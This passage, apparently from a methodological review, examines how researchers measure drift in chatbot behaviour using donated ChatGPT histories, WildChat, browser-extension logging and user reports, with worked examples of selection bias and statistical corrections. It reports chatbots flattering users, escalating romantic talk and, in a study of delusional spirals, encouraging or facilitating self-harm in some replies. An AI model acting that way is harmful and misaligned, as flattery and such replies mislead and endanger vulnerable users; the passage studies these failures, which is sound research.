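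The history effect could also account for part of the rise, since saved memories arrived in April 2024, shortly before ChatGPT's language began to change. Users' custom instructions could have a similar effect. Comparing donors who had saved memories with those who had none would help test this, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

Changes to the product probably caused most of the increase, but the evidence doesn't show whether the language model, the system prompt or the memory feature was responsible. To separate these possible causes, researchers would have to send the same questions to different versions, for example by replaying donated messages.

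### Why users followed more suggestions

The rise in followed suggestions is harder to interpret, because it depends on both sides:

*share of turns followed = share with a suggestion × share of suggestions followed*

Over the whole period, ChatGPT made a suggestion in 42.9 percent of turns, and users followed 42.7 percent of these suggestions, so they followed a suggestion in 18.3 percent of all turns. That last figure could rise because ChatGPT made suggestions more often, even if users were no more likely to follow each one. Karnam and colleagues report that after GPT-4o's release ChatGPT made more suggestions and users became more likely to respond in line with them, but they don't give the share of suggestions followed in each month, which would separate the two changes.

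Longer conversations are also more likely to be counted, because a conversation counts if the user follows even one suggestion. With a constant 4 percent chance per turn, users would follow at least one suggestion in 12 percent of three-turn conversations and 22 percent of six-turn ones. Reaching 50 percent would take about 17 turns. Longer conversations may therefore have inflated the increase but are unlikely to explain all of it. The exact size of the increase is also uncertain, because Karnam and colleagues describe the figures as shares of conversations but refer to a graph of shares of turns.

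The same caution applies to the growth in companion use from 40 to nearly 70 percent of donors, because a person who uses ChatGPT more often has more chances to treat it as a companion at least once in a month. The average share of companion turns does not have this problem, and it rose much less.

### Whether individual users change

The average across users can change over time even if no individual user's behavior does. If existing users ask for emotional support in 10 percent of their conversations, and an equal number of new users join who do so in 30 percent of theirs, the average rises from 10 to 20 percent.

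In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found this pattern among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Their data came from the company's logs rather than donations, and included 812,650 conversations from 11,905 randomly chosen users between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months, so that most histories would start near a person's first conversation. They compared the first and last quarters of each user's active days.

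Individual users' habits changed little. The complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6 to 10 percent. The change across the whole population was about three times as large, and the differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times as large. Frequent users had written differently from the start. Most of the overall trend came from people who joined later and behaved differently from earlier users.

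This result weakens explanations of drift that depend on users gradually learning to ask for something else. But the study lasted six months and measured broad features such as the type of task, not how warmly people wrote or how much they confided. Opposite changes in individual users would also cancel out in the averages.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found more change over a longer period. They collected 202,590 conversations, dating from December 2022 to February 2026, from 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In all four countries, people at first mainly expressed themselves, rather than asking for information or assigning a task, in only a small percentage of conversations, but this later grew to about 20 percent or higher. The same growth appeared within individual users' histories, so the arrival of new users can't fully explain the increase.

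Both studies may be right, since people could keep using a chatbot for much the same tasks over six months and still become more expressive over three years. The products also differed, and the ChatGPT users may have been responding to a chatbot that had become more personal. Following the same people is the safer way to study drift, but it doesn't separate their own changes from their reactions to the product.

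### Comparing donations with WildChat and ShareGPT

Public collections of conversations are easier to obtain than donations. WildChat, which several of the simulation studies used, came from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their conversations recorded. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the largest public version covers April 2023 to July 2025, omits conversations flagged as toxic and identifies users only by a scrambled internet address. ShareGPT contains conversations users chose to share through a browser extension, so it offers isolated exchanges rather than histories.

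WildChat has about 4.7 million conversations, but nearly 95 percent of its users had only one. Just 837 users met Karnam and colleagues' requirement of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The researchers compared a random sample of 300 of these users with their own donors.

| Average | WildChat's heavy users | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
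| Length of a conversation | 0.4 hours | 16.6 hours |
| Period of activity | 333 days | 714 days |

Karnam and colleagues argue that WildChat's users may have behaved differently because they knew they were being recorded. This is much less of a problem for donations, because donors wrote most of their messages before hearing of the study. But the table doesn't measure the effect of being observed. WildChat attracted people who wanted free access to a model on a site for software developers, and their tasks may have required fewer turns.

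Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resembled Bing Copilot's most frequent users more than its occasional ones. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5 percent of WildChat conversations and 5.1 percent of Copilot conversations. For creative writing, the figures were 21.6 and 3.5 percent. Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024 because WildChat's later months contain many nearly identical requests, apparently from automated programs.

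An IP address also doesn't reliably identify a user. People may share an address or use several, so an apparent change in a user's behavior could be a different person typing. Because WildChat reached OpenAI's models through the API, researchers can't use its conversations to study how ChatGPT's own system prompt or memory affected an answer. WildChat is still a useful source of realistic messages, but donations are much better for tracking drift in ChatGPT.

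### Donations from four chatbots

Nearly all donation studies have examined ChatGPT. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended Karnam and colleagues' procedure to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

| Chatbot | Donors | Conversations | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 310 | 143,730 | 690,754 |
| Claude | 102 | 9,267 | 64,354 |
| Grok | 100 | 9,005 | 53,840 |
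| DeepSeek | 101 | 9,262 | 36,020 |

The companies' exports differ, so the researchers converted them to a common format and left missing fields blank. DeepSeek's files, for instance, don't include the queries the chatbot sent to its search engine. The study breaks down some of its results by model for the other three products but lists no models for Claude. Without a model label, researchers would have to infer Claude's version from the date alone.

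Cleaning can also change the totals. The ChatGPT collection adds ten donors to Karnam and colleagues' data and has more conversations, but about 135,000 fewer turns. The two teams probably counted or filtered turns differently. A researcher who combined their published figures might mistake the lower turn count for a shift toward shorter conversations.

All four chatbots searched the web in a growing share of their answers. For ChatGPT, the share generally rose within every topic, including travel, where searches were common, and health, where they were rarer. A change in topics therefore probably does not explain the rise, though people may have begun asking for more recent information within each topic.

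To test how the chatbots themselves affect how often searches happen, Amani and colleagues sent 1,000 donated opening messages, screened for personal information, to the companies' models through the API. GPT-5.3 ran searches in response to 140 of the messages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 825. OpenAI's o4-mini did so for 634 messages with its own search instructions but only 478 with those written for GPT-5.3, so a provider could change how often its chatbot searches just by rewriting the system prompt.

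## Who donates, what they delete and how this biases the results

Researchers see a conversation only if they recruit the user and she agrees to donate, completes the export and leaves that conversation in the file. Each step filters out some people or conversations. If getting through a step depends on how the chatbot treated the user, selection bias will make the donated histories misrepresent how it treats users in general.

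### How many people pass each filter

Researchers usually recruit donors through websites that pay people for online tasks. Of the 300 ChatGPT users whom Karnam and colleagues recruited through Prolific, 61 percent were men and only four were 65 or older. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a similar site, Clickworker, and two thirds of their donors were men, although women outnumbered men among donors in Brazil. Many studies also require regular use. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. When the same researchers later surveyed 500 Prolific workers, 37 percent did not use ChatGPT that often.

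In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) measured agreement and completion separately. They asked 913 German Facebook users to download two files from Facebook and upload them to a research website. Of these, 725 agreed but only 345 succeeded. These rates may be higher than they would be in the general public, because everyone in the study already had tracking software on a computer or phone.

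The table compares this result with two earlier Dutch studies that Keusch and colleagues describe and three more recent ones. Wedel and Ohme (2026), in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, asked a German online panel for social media data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, asked for data from American users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters. The last row shows the weekly ChatGPT users.

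| Data requested | People asked | Agreed | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook files | 913 | 79% | 38% |
| Instagram files, from adolescents | 388 | 38% | 26% |
| Screenshots of phone screen time | 404 | 76% | 11% |
| Files from up to four social media platforms | 2,318 | – | 13% |
| Character.AI chats | 1,131 | – | 21% |
| ChatGPT histories | 2,884 | – | 27% |

Agreeing to donate data selects for different traits than completing the donation. Among Facebook users who refused, the most common reason was concern about privacy or possible misuse of their data. Of the 41 users who explained why they had agreed but not donated, 83 percent described technical problems. People with more trust in researchers were more likely both to agree and to finish, while those with more trust in Facebook were less likely to finish. If chatbot users behave similarly, donors will trust the provider less than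 other users do.

These rates may not hold for a new product. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, cite evidence that both donation rates and the traits that predict donation differ between platforms. According to *How Much Data Should I Request*, people who were asked for more data completed the task less often, probably because larger files take longer to arrive. The heaviest ChatGPT users could therefore be the most likely to give up while waiting.

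### What donors delete

Wedel and Ohme let participants search their files and delete anything before uploading them. In the first wave, in August and September 2024, 40 of 297 donors (13.5 percent) deleted something. In the second, about six months later, 17 of 162 did (10.5 percent). Donors who deleted data were younger on average (31, compared with 38 for the others), but the two groups did not differ reliably in gender, education or politics.

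Few people deleted anything. In the categories they edited, those who did removed on average about 80 percent of their Facebook entries and 15 to 26 percent of their YouTube entries. They tended to remove comments, searches and lists of accounts they followed. No one deleted anything from their TikTok viewing history, which consists of links and times.

Donors who left such links in had not necessarily checked them. *The Challenges of Working with TikTok Data Donations* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk about a Dutch project in which some users had encountered hundreds of thousands of videos, far too many to review. Chatbot histories are easier to judge at a glance because they are mostly readable text and often have titles. This could make deletion more common, but there seem to be no comparable published rates for chatbots.

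People's willingness to share data can also depend on its subject. *Donate or Create* (2025) describes a study that asked people for their own social media posts about particular emotions. They completed the task more often when the emotion was joy. Some of those who declined cited privacy, but others had no suitable post, so reluctance explains only part of the difference.

Even a few deletions can change a result. Suppose the woman with the bakery plan has 200 conversations, and the chatbot flatters her in 40 of them, or 20 percent. She deletes 25 in which she was upset, and 20 of those contain flattery. Flattery then appears in 20 of the remaining 175 conversations, or 11 percent. If most of the deleted conversations were recent, researchers might conclude that flattery had declined when it had increased. A donation tool could reveal the problem by recording how many conversations the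 donor removed from each month, without keeping the text.

A donated ChatGPT history leaves out conversations the donor had with other AI services. In the project with weekly ChatGPT users, 76.5 percent of the 408 people in the final analysis also used another AI service more than once a month. Someone who discusses work with ChatGPT and loneliness with Character.AI would look less lonely in her ChatGPT history than she is.

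Researchers also remove some of the donated conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses 553 transcripts that users of the companion products Replika and Character.AI chose to share. The researchers excluded very short transcripts and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. This left 47 of 57 transcripts from Replika but only 98 of 496 from Character.AI.

### How unequal willingness distorts a rate

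Suppose that 5 percent of a chatbot's users experience harmful drift, such as growing encouragement of a dangerous plan. Let *p* be their share of all users and *r* their donation rate divided by everyone else's. Their share of donors is then

*q = pr / (pr + 1 − p)*

The table applies this to 10,000 users, of whom 500 experience harmful drift. One in ten of the others donates.

| Donation rate of affected users | Affected donors | Other donors | Affected share of donors |
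|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of other users | 25 | 950 | 2.6% |
| The same | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Four times that of other users | 200 | 950 | 17.4% |

The highest estimate is almost seven times the lowest, although the chatbot behaved identically in all three cases. Recruiting ten times as many donors would not change the percentages, but would make them look more precise.

Users harmed by a chatbot may donate less often because they feel ashamed, or more often because they want researchers to see what happened. After accounting for other differences, Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who donated their chats reported lower well-being and were more willing to confide in chatbots than those who didn't donate. This suggests that donated chats may overrepresent vulnerable users, but a user can have low well-being without having been harmed by a chatbot.

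### Why following the same people does not solve the problem

Comparing each donor with herself at an earlier date removes the influence of stable characteristics, such as age or a general tendency to confide, but the results are still biased if the change being measured affects whether she donates.

In a hypothetical study, 200 people donate their data in January. By July, the rate of flattery has risen by 20 percentage points for half of them and has not changed for the rest, so the average rise is 10 points. The people who received more flattery are annoyed, and only 30 percent of them donate again, compared with 60 percent of the others. The July sample therefore contains 30 people with a rise of 20 points and 60 with no rise, for an average of 6.7 points. If the two return rates were reversed, the average would be 13.3. Both averages are wrong because of who donated again, even though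 the researchers followed the same individuals and measured each one correctly.

A single export has the same weakness, even though it covers both months and nobody can drop out between them. The user decides in July, after the change, whether to donate. Getting consent in January helps only if people still donate in July.

In Wedel and Ohme's study, 68 percent of first-wave donors gave nothing in the second wave. Their counts imply that only 3 of the 40 people who had deleted data donated again, compared with 92 of the 257 who had deleted nothing. Wedel and Ohme suggest that donors may become more comfortable with experience, or that less trusting people may drop out. The second explanation fits better because none of the three who returned stopped deleting data, although three people are too few to settle the matter.

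The ChatGPT project provides some evidence that people who share their data use ChatGPT about as often as those who don't. Its researchers later asked the 767 donors for a different file, their record of completed Prolific studies, and 425 provided it. Those who provided the file had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for those who did not. But all of them had already donated once, and the comparison covered how much they used ChatGPT, not how it had responded to them.

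### Entry rules and survivorship

Karnam and colleagues' minimum of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity is sensible for a study of long-term change, since five conversations are too few to measure a trend. But it introduces survivorship bias, because the study includes only people who stayed long enough to qualify. A user who disliked ChatGPT's growing friendliness and quit after 40 conversations would not appear in the data. Anyone who used ChatGPT more because of that friendliness would be more likely to qualify.

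Studies that didn't require donors to have at least 100 conversations show how many people that requirement can exclude. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's median donor had 60 conversations, and a quarter had 15 or fewer. More than half of the donors in each of their four countries would have failed the requirement. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, the median was 105.5 conversations, so the requirement would have excluded nearly half of the donors.

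Because of this rule, Karnam and colleagues' figures for 2023 describe people who already were or later became long-term users, not everyone who tried ChatGPT that year. The rise in human-like language may be real for this group without applying to people who left. A rule based on the number of conversations can also exclude someone who talks to a chatbot every day in one long thread.

Researchers can test how much requiring a minimum number of conversations affects the results by repeating the analysis with minimums of, say, 20, 50 and 100. They can also recruit former users who still have their accounts. Neither approach would include people who deleted their accounts and kept no copy of their conversations.

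### The Heckman correction

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for selection statistically. Of 2,836 people who enrolled in their study, 1,417 were eligible and 1,131 completed a survey. Only 237 of these also donated their chats, for an extra $20. Donors had to install a Chrome extension that exported their conversations, and they could choose which ones to share.

The researchers wanted to know whether people who used chatbots more for companionship had lower well-being. They knew everyone's well-being from the survey, but they could calculate the share of companionship conversations only for donors. They therefore used a Heckman selection model, which in its standard two-step form works as follows:

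1. Use the whole survey sample to estimate each person's chance of donating. Zhang and colleagues based this on age, gender, relationship status and how long the person had used Character.AI. The equation gives each person a score *z*, and the chance of donating is *Φ(z)*, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.
2. For each donor, calculate the correction term *λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)*, where *φ(z)* is the height of the bell curve at *z*. The term is larger for people who donated despite a low estimated chance. They probably had some unmeasured reason to donate, such as an unusually strong experience with the chatbot.
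3. Add *λ* to the regression that relates companionship to well-being among donors. If its coefficient differs clearly from zero, the unmeasured reasons for donating are related to well-being. The regression then separates their influence from that of companionship.

In Zhang and colleagues' first equation, being single raised *z* by 0.32. That is enough to raise a person's chance of donating from 17 percent to about 26 percent and lower *λ* from 1.49 to 1.24. The correction therefore treats a donor in a relationship as more unusual than an otherwise identical single donor.

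After the correction, a larger share of companionship conversations was still associated with lower well-being (coefficient −0.27, 95 percent confidence interval −0.46 to −0.09). Two analyses of all 1,131 survey participants, based on how they described their use, also linked companionship use to lower well-being. This agreement is more reassuring than the correction alone, but none of the analyses shows that companionship use lowers well-being rather than lower well-being leading to companionship use.

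The model assumes that the unmeasured influences on donating and on the outcome follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), which researchers can't fully check. To avoid relying on this assumption alone, they need at least one variable that affects whether people donate but doesn't directly affect the outcome.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, every characteristic in the donation equation also appeared in the equation for well-being, so the correction depended entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. The donation equation also left out willingness to confide and intensity of use, which a separate analysis had linked to donating. In that analysis, heavier users were less likely to donate, although the accompanying text states the opposite. The model corrects for people who withheld all their chats but not for donors who withheld some.

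A study of drift could create the missing variable by randomly offering some people $5 and others $20 for their data. The offer can't change how a chatbot behaved in the past, so it affects only the decision to donate. But it has to affect that decision noticeably. Keusch and colleagues randomly varied whether their request stressed the benefit of donating or the loss from not donating, but the wording made no difference, so it would not have worked for this purpose.

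### Weighting and worst-case bounds

Weighting is simpler. Each donor counts as *1/d* people, where *d* is the donation rate in her group. In the first case from the earlier table, affected users donated at a rate of 5 percent, so each of the 25 affected donors would count as 20 people. Each of the 950 other donors would count as 10. The weighted totals are 500 and 9,500, which gives the correct share of affected users, 5 percent.

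Researchers don't know which non-donors experienced harmful drift, so they can't calculate separate donation rates for affected and unaffected users. They might weight by age instead, but the estimate would remain 2.6 percent if drift and affected users' reluctance to donate were the same at every age. Weighting works only if donors and non-donors within each group have had similar experiences. Asking everyone about bad experiences before requesting a donation would make this assumption more plausible.

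Worst-case bounds avoid assumptions about non-donors altogether. If a share *s* of people donate and a share *q* of donors have some characteristic, the true share among everyone asked must lie between

*sq* and *sq + (1 − s)*

The lower bound assumes that none of the non-donors have the characteristic, and the upper bound assumes that all of them do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 237 of the 1,131 survey participants donated their chats (*s* = 21 percent), and 92.9 percent of these donors had at least one companionship conversation among the chats they shared. The true share among all survey participants could therefore be anywhere from 19.5 to 98.5 percent. The gap between the bounds always equals the share who did not donate, here 79 points. When researchers estimate a change over time, bounds this wide usually can't establish whether it is an increase or a decrease.

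Researchers can narrow the range by stating how far they think donation rates might differ. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

*p = q / (q + r(1 − q))*

Suppose 10 percent of donors show harmful drift. If affected users are between half and four times as likely to donate as others (*r* between 0.5 and 4), the true rate lies between 2.7 and 18.2 percent. Reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting 10 percent with a small margin of error. Readers who find the assumption about *r* unreasonable can substitute their own.

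### A sample chosen because harm had occurred

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study led by Jared Moore, deliberately looked for harmed users. The researchers advertised for volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026 and obtained other logs through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists referred some participants, and some logs came from relatives. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions, which left 19 people.

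This is a good way to study a rare problem in detail, because a random sample of a few hundred donors might contain no cases of it. The logs show that the conversations took place and record what the chatbots wrote. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 percent. Even a few replies that encouraged or facilitated self-harm are enough to show that the safeguards could fail.

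The study can't show how often chatbots harm people, because the researchers chose participants who reported harm. All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking, but this isn't a finding, because logs without such signs were ineligible.

The study also can't establish that flattery caused the delusions. The researchers labeled more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, using a broad definition that included summarizing the user's statements back to them. Without logs from unharmed users scored in the same way, no one can tell whether that figure is unusual. Zhao and colleagues describe how to make this comparison with donated histories. Researchers would use a separate measure, such as a clinical assessment, to identify people with and without the problem, then compare their histories over similar periods. This could show whether flattery was more common before harm,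 as long as flattery did not affect who donated in either group.

Comparisons within the 19 logs are somewhat more informative because they don't depend on a comparison with other people. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. These patterns could be peculiar to users who came to harm. The cause is also unclear, because someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to express love and to keep talking.

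Researchers can learn little from the logs about what causes drift. About 81 percent of the chats were with GPT-4o, too few were with GPT-5 to compare the two, and the researchers couldn't identify the model for nine participants. Many logs also covered only part of a person's history, so the period before the delusions began may be missing. Researchers can still use the conversations to design realistic tests, as *DelusionEval* did with real messages from people in similar situations.

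## Logging conversations through a browser extension

People who install a browser extension agree to share their conversations before having them, while people who donate a chatbot history decide afterward. If the woman with the bakery plan installs an extension in January, a change in the chatbot in March can't affect whether she joined the study, although it can still affect whether she stays.

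### How an extension reads a chat

A browser extension is a small program that a user adds to a browser such as Chrome and that can read the pages she opens. On a chatbot's website, each message sits inside an element of the page's code. The extension's developers write selectors, which are rules for finding those elements, and the extension copies the text inside them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, describe an extension that works in four steps:

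1. It checks the page at intervals and copies new messages from the user and the chatbot.
2. It gives each new conversation a number and a time, and notes the page's address, which helps to identify the model.
3. It keeps the record on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which she can delete any conversation.
4. It sends the rest to a server, where a script removes names, addresses and phone numbers.

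Don-Yehiya and colleagues built the ShareLM browser extension to collect public data for research and model development, and tried it with only ten people. A banner on the page shows that the extension is recording and lets the user pause it. ShareLM identifies users by a random number created at installation, so someone who bought a new computer would probably look like a new person. A year-long study would need a more durable identifier.

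Other extensions filter conversations by subject. BITE, a research extension for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, runs a language model locally to check for nine topics, such as travel and homework, and asks for a rating only if the conversation fits one of them. In a test on 200 public conversations, the model chose the right category 77 percent of the time. Such errors matter more if an extension discards the conversations its filter rejects, because researchers can't recover the text later.

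An extension can also measure use without reading any messages. *GPTFOOTPRINT* (Graves, Peng and colleagues, 2025) counted the requests the browser sent to ChatGPT's server. This keeps the messages private, but reveals only when and how often someone used ChatGPT.

### Conversations that users choose to submit

An extension that logs continuously captures every supported conversation unless the user intervenes. Other extensions collect a conversation only when the user submits it. ShareGPT, for example, required users to click a button each time.

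*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed version with 26 college students over two weeks. Students pasted in a ChatGPT share link, described the purpose and outcome of the conversation, and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers' server then fetched the text through the link, so the extension never had to read the chat page. The researchers analyzed 194 of the 206 submitted reports because the links in the other 12 no longer worked.

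Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but 23.1 percent of the conversations failed in some way, according to the students' comments or ratings. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave the conversation a 4, though the student noted that about 10 percent of the information was wrong. A drift study that collected only ratings could miss an increase in problems like this.

Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for single questions. Longer conversations in a log may therefore mean that users are struggling rather than becoming attached to the chatbot.

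The researchers asked for conversations that seemed worth reflecting on, so the 23.1 percent is not ChatGPT's general failure rate. Users' sense of what is worth reporting can also change. If they get used to flattery, they may stop submitting examples of it, and the measured rate will fall even though the chatbot behaves as before. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also recording a random sample of conversations automatically, which would show how much the submitted ones differ from the rest.

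### Asking for a second opinion two days later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used BITE to study how people's opinions of an answer change after they act on it. Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 69 percent of them about homework, and prompted users for a rating soon after each one.

BITE asked again when the user opened an email that seemed related to the conversation. It first checked that both were about the same topic, then compared the set of words in the conversation, *A*, with the set in the email, *B*:

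*J = (words in both A and B) / (words in A or B)*

A score above 0.5 triggered the second request. This rule favors short conversations. If a hotel confirmation email contains 100 different words and the conversation contains 300, *J* can't exceed 100/300, or 0.33, even if every word in the email also appears in the conversation.

Participants rated 71 conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. The table shows how many ratings changed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real tendency to change.

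| Rating | Raised | Lowered | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | Above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | Above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Some people lowered their ratings after checking an answer. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

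The evidence for a general fall in trust is weak. Twenty-nine downward changes in clarity and no upward ones would give a p-value far below 0.068 if the test treated each rating as independent, so the researchers probably compared averages for each participant. That would be the better method, since one person's ratings are related, but it leaves a sample of eight. Five independent tests would also have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if nothing had changed.

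The answers stayed the same and only the users' opinions of them changed, so these results are not evidence of drift either. They suggest that a study of drift should collect ratings after the same delay each time. If researchers asked for ratings right after each conversation in January but two days after it in July, trust might appear to have fallen even though the chatbot was no worse.

### What two weeks can reveal about slow change

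Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 20 percent of conversations and the rate rises by one percentage point a month. Between the first and second weeks of a study, the rate would rise by about a quarter of a point. With BITE's 182 conversations split evenly between the weeks, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points, assuming the conversations are independent.

Reducing the margin of error to a quarter of a point would take almost 200,000 conversations in each week, or about 17,000 people using the chatbot as often as BITE's participants did. Running the study for longer is much more efficient. If the same eight people continued for a year, they would produce about 390 conversations a month. The rate would rise by 11 points between the first month and the twelfth, and the margin would be about 6 points. Eight people would still be too few to represent the public,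 but the study could detect a change of this size in their conversations.

Neither BITE nor MonitrLLM was designed to detect slow change, and both teams acknowledge the limits of a two-week study. Donated histories like those Karnam and colleagues collected have a clear advantage here because they can go back years.

### What logging adds to donation

An extension can save pages as the user saw them, which is how Chen and colleagues studied YouTube. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool for web search that saves a copy of each results page, including any AI-generated summary. On a chatbot's page, a saved copy could include warnings, suggested questions and the sources listed under a personalized answer. BITE would miss most of this because it copies only the text of messages. He, Xia and colleagues plan to extend their tool to chatbots.

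Logging can also preserve conversations that the user later deletes from her account, and it could cover temporary chats. These records fill some gaps in an export, unless she also removes them from the extension.

Researchers can also ask users about a conversation while they still remember it. The bakery owner may know on the day that she wanted criticism and got praise, but forget by the time she donates her history six months later. An extension could also save a dated copy of the chatbot's memory page each time she opened it.

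Logging does not show what caused a change in a chatbot's behavior, because the extension records which questions people ask and which version answers them without controlling either. Mitchell and colleagues note that records of ordinary use are more realistic than controlled experiments but are not designed to establish causes.

### Phones, other browsers and earlier conversations

The largest gap comes from phones, because a browser extension can't record conversations in a separate app. ChatGPT's phone app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower (2026). *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* reports the firm's estimate that about 110 million Americans, more than half of the country's chatbot users, used chatbots only through mobile apps in 2025.

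The phone conversations that an extension misses also differ from those on computers. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that health was the most common topic on phones at every hour, while work and technology dominated on computers during business hours. Logging may therefore miss many of the personal conversations in which flattery or dependence matters most.

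This gap can also produce false drift. Suppose a chatbot flatters a user in 30 percent of her personal conversations and 10 percent of her work conversations. In January, half of the conversations on her computer are personal, so the extension records flattery in 20 percent of them. By July, she has moved most of her personal conversations to her phone, and only a tenth of the conversations on her computer are personal. The recorded rate falls to 12 percent, although the chatbot treats her as before. An export from her account would reveal the problem, because it covers her conversations on every device.

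Web-tracking studies also miss some of the devices people use. *Uncovering digital trace data biases* (Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 70 percent of participants in commercial panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy used at least one device or browser that the researchers could not track. Whether someone was fully tracked depended mainly on which devices they used and how many, so weighting by age or gender would probably not correct the problem. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science recommends asking participants about their untracked devices and encouraging them to install tracking software on all of them. A browser extension cannot record chatbot apps, so researchers who rely on one can only ask participants about their app use.

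An extension built for one browser also misses conversations in others. BITE accepted only people who mainly used Chrome, and He and colleagues would have to rewrite their extension for Firefox or Safari. Graves and colleagues asked their nine participants to use ChatGPT only in Chrome for a week, which avoids this problem but may change people's habits.

Graves and colleagues measured use before installation by having participants run their exported chat histories through a program that counted their messages. The participants' total use rose by 18.6 percent during the trial, even though the extension displayed ChatGPT's energy and water consumption to discourage use. One participant, whose use rose by 1,500 percent, attributed the increase partly to necessary writing. In a group this small, a change in one person's workload can hide any effect of the extension.

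### How recording changes behavior

*Exposed* (2025), a study of online tracking, warns that people may hold back when they know software is recording them. *How we browse* (2021) describes a test of this with a browsing extension. Participants were about equally active in the first and second halves of the study, and only 2 of 31 said they had changed their behavior. This is mildly reassuring, but people who held back throughout would also show steady activity. The test measured how much people browsed, but not whether they avoided sensitive subjects.

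If participants hold back equally throughout a study, comparisons between months may still be sound. A bigger problem arises if they gradually forget that the extension is recording them. The bakery owner might discuss only recipes in January but confide her fears about debt by April, and the chatbot might respond more warmly. This use effect would look like drift in the chatbot's behavior. Researchers could check for it by comparing her logged messages with messages she exported from before the study.

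The study's questions can also change how participants see the chatbot. One BITE participant said the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot affirmed her, and she began to take its praise less seriously. A study of flattery could randomly assign some participants to receive no questions, then compare how the two groups' conversations develop.

Many participants may also leave before a slow change becomes visible. In *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018), 42 of 80 people kept using a research extension for a second two-month period. If the same proportion stayed in each later period, about three would remain for a full year. The people who stay longest are probably more committed, so dropout might slow, but researchers would still need to recruit many more people for a year-long study than they expect to keep.

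### When the website changes

An extension finds messages using selectors written for a particular page layout, and these may stop working when the provider redesigns the page. *Social-Annotate* (Najafi, Uluturk and Varol, 2026) warns that such tools can fail silently and leave gaps that are hard to detect afterward. An empty log could mean that the extension broke, that the user removed it, or that she stopped using the chatbot. A daily signal from the extension would show that it was still installed, but not that it was reading messages correctly.

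Partial logging failures are more misleading than complete ones. For example, if a provider moves the chatbot's closing suggestions out of its answers and into separate buttons, an extension that copies only the answers will record a sudden fall in suggestions, although users still see them. If the provider releases a new model on the same day, researchers could easily mistake the recording error for an effect of the update.

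Najafi and colleagues use language models to repair their social media extension. A model reads the new page's code and proposes selectors, software tests them in a real browser, and a person approves the change. The system worked on all five archived versions of X from 2010 to 2026, though it couldn't recover the posting times from the oldest. The researchers did not test it on chatbots or on pages where content appears only after a click. The repair can't restore messages that the extension missed while it was broken.

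Regular checks can limit the damage. He and colleagues include a dry run that simulates a search session before data collection begins. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people check chatbots' answers, monitored the interface for changes throughout its experiment. For a long study of a chatbot, researchers could send a few messages from their own account every day and compare the extension's record with what appeared on the screen. If they also saved the full page, they could extract any missing text after fixing the selectors.

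## Surveys, diaries and complaints from users

Logs and donated histories record what a chatbot wrote but seldom show why people asked or what they did afterward. Researchers have to learn that from users, whose attention, memory and willingness to speak up can change even when the chatbot stays the same.

### Four kinds of user report

- In a repeated survey, researchers ask the same questions every few weeks or months, either of the same people or of a new sample each time.
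- In a diary study, participants write a short entry soon after each session or at the end of the day, before they forget the details.
- In a complaint, someone describes a problem to the provider, a regulator, a support group or an incident database, which is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm.
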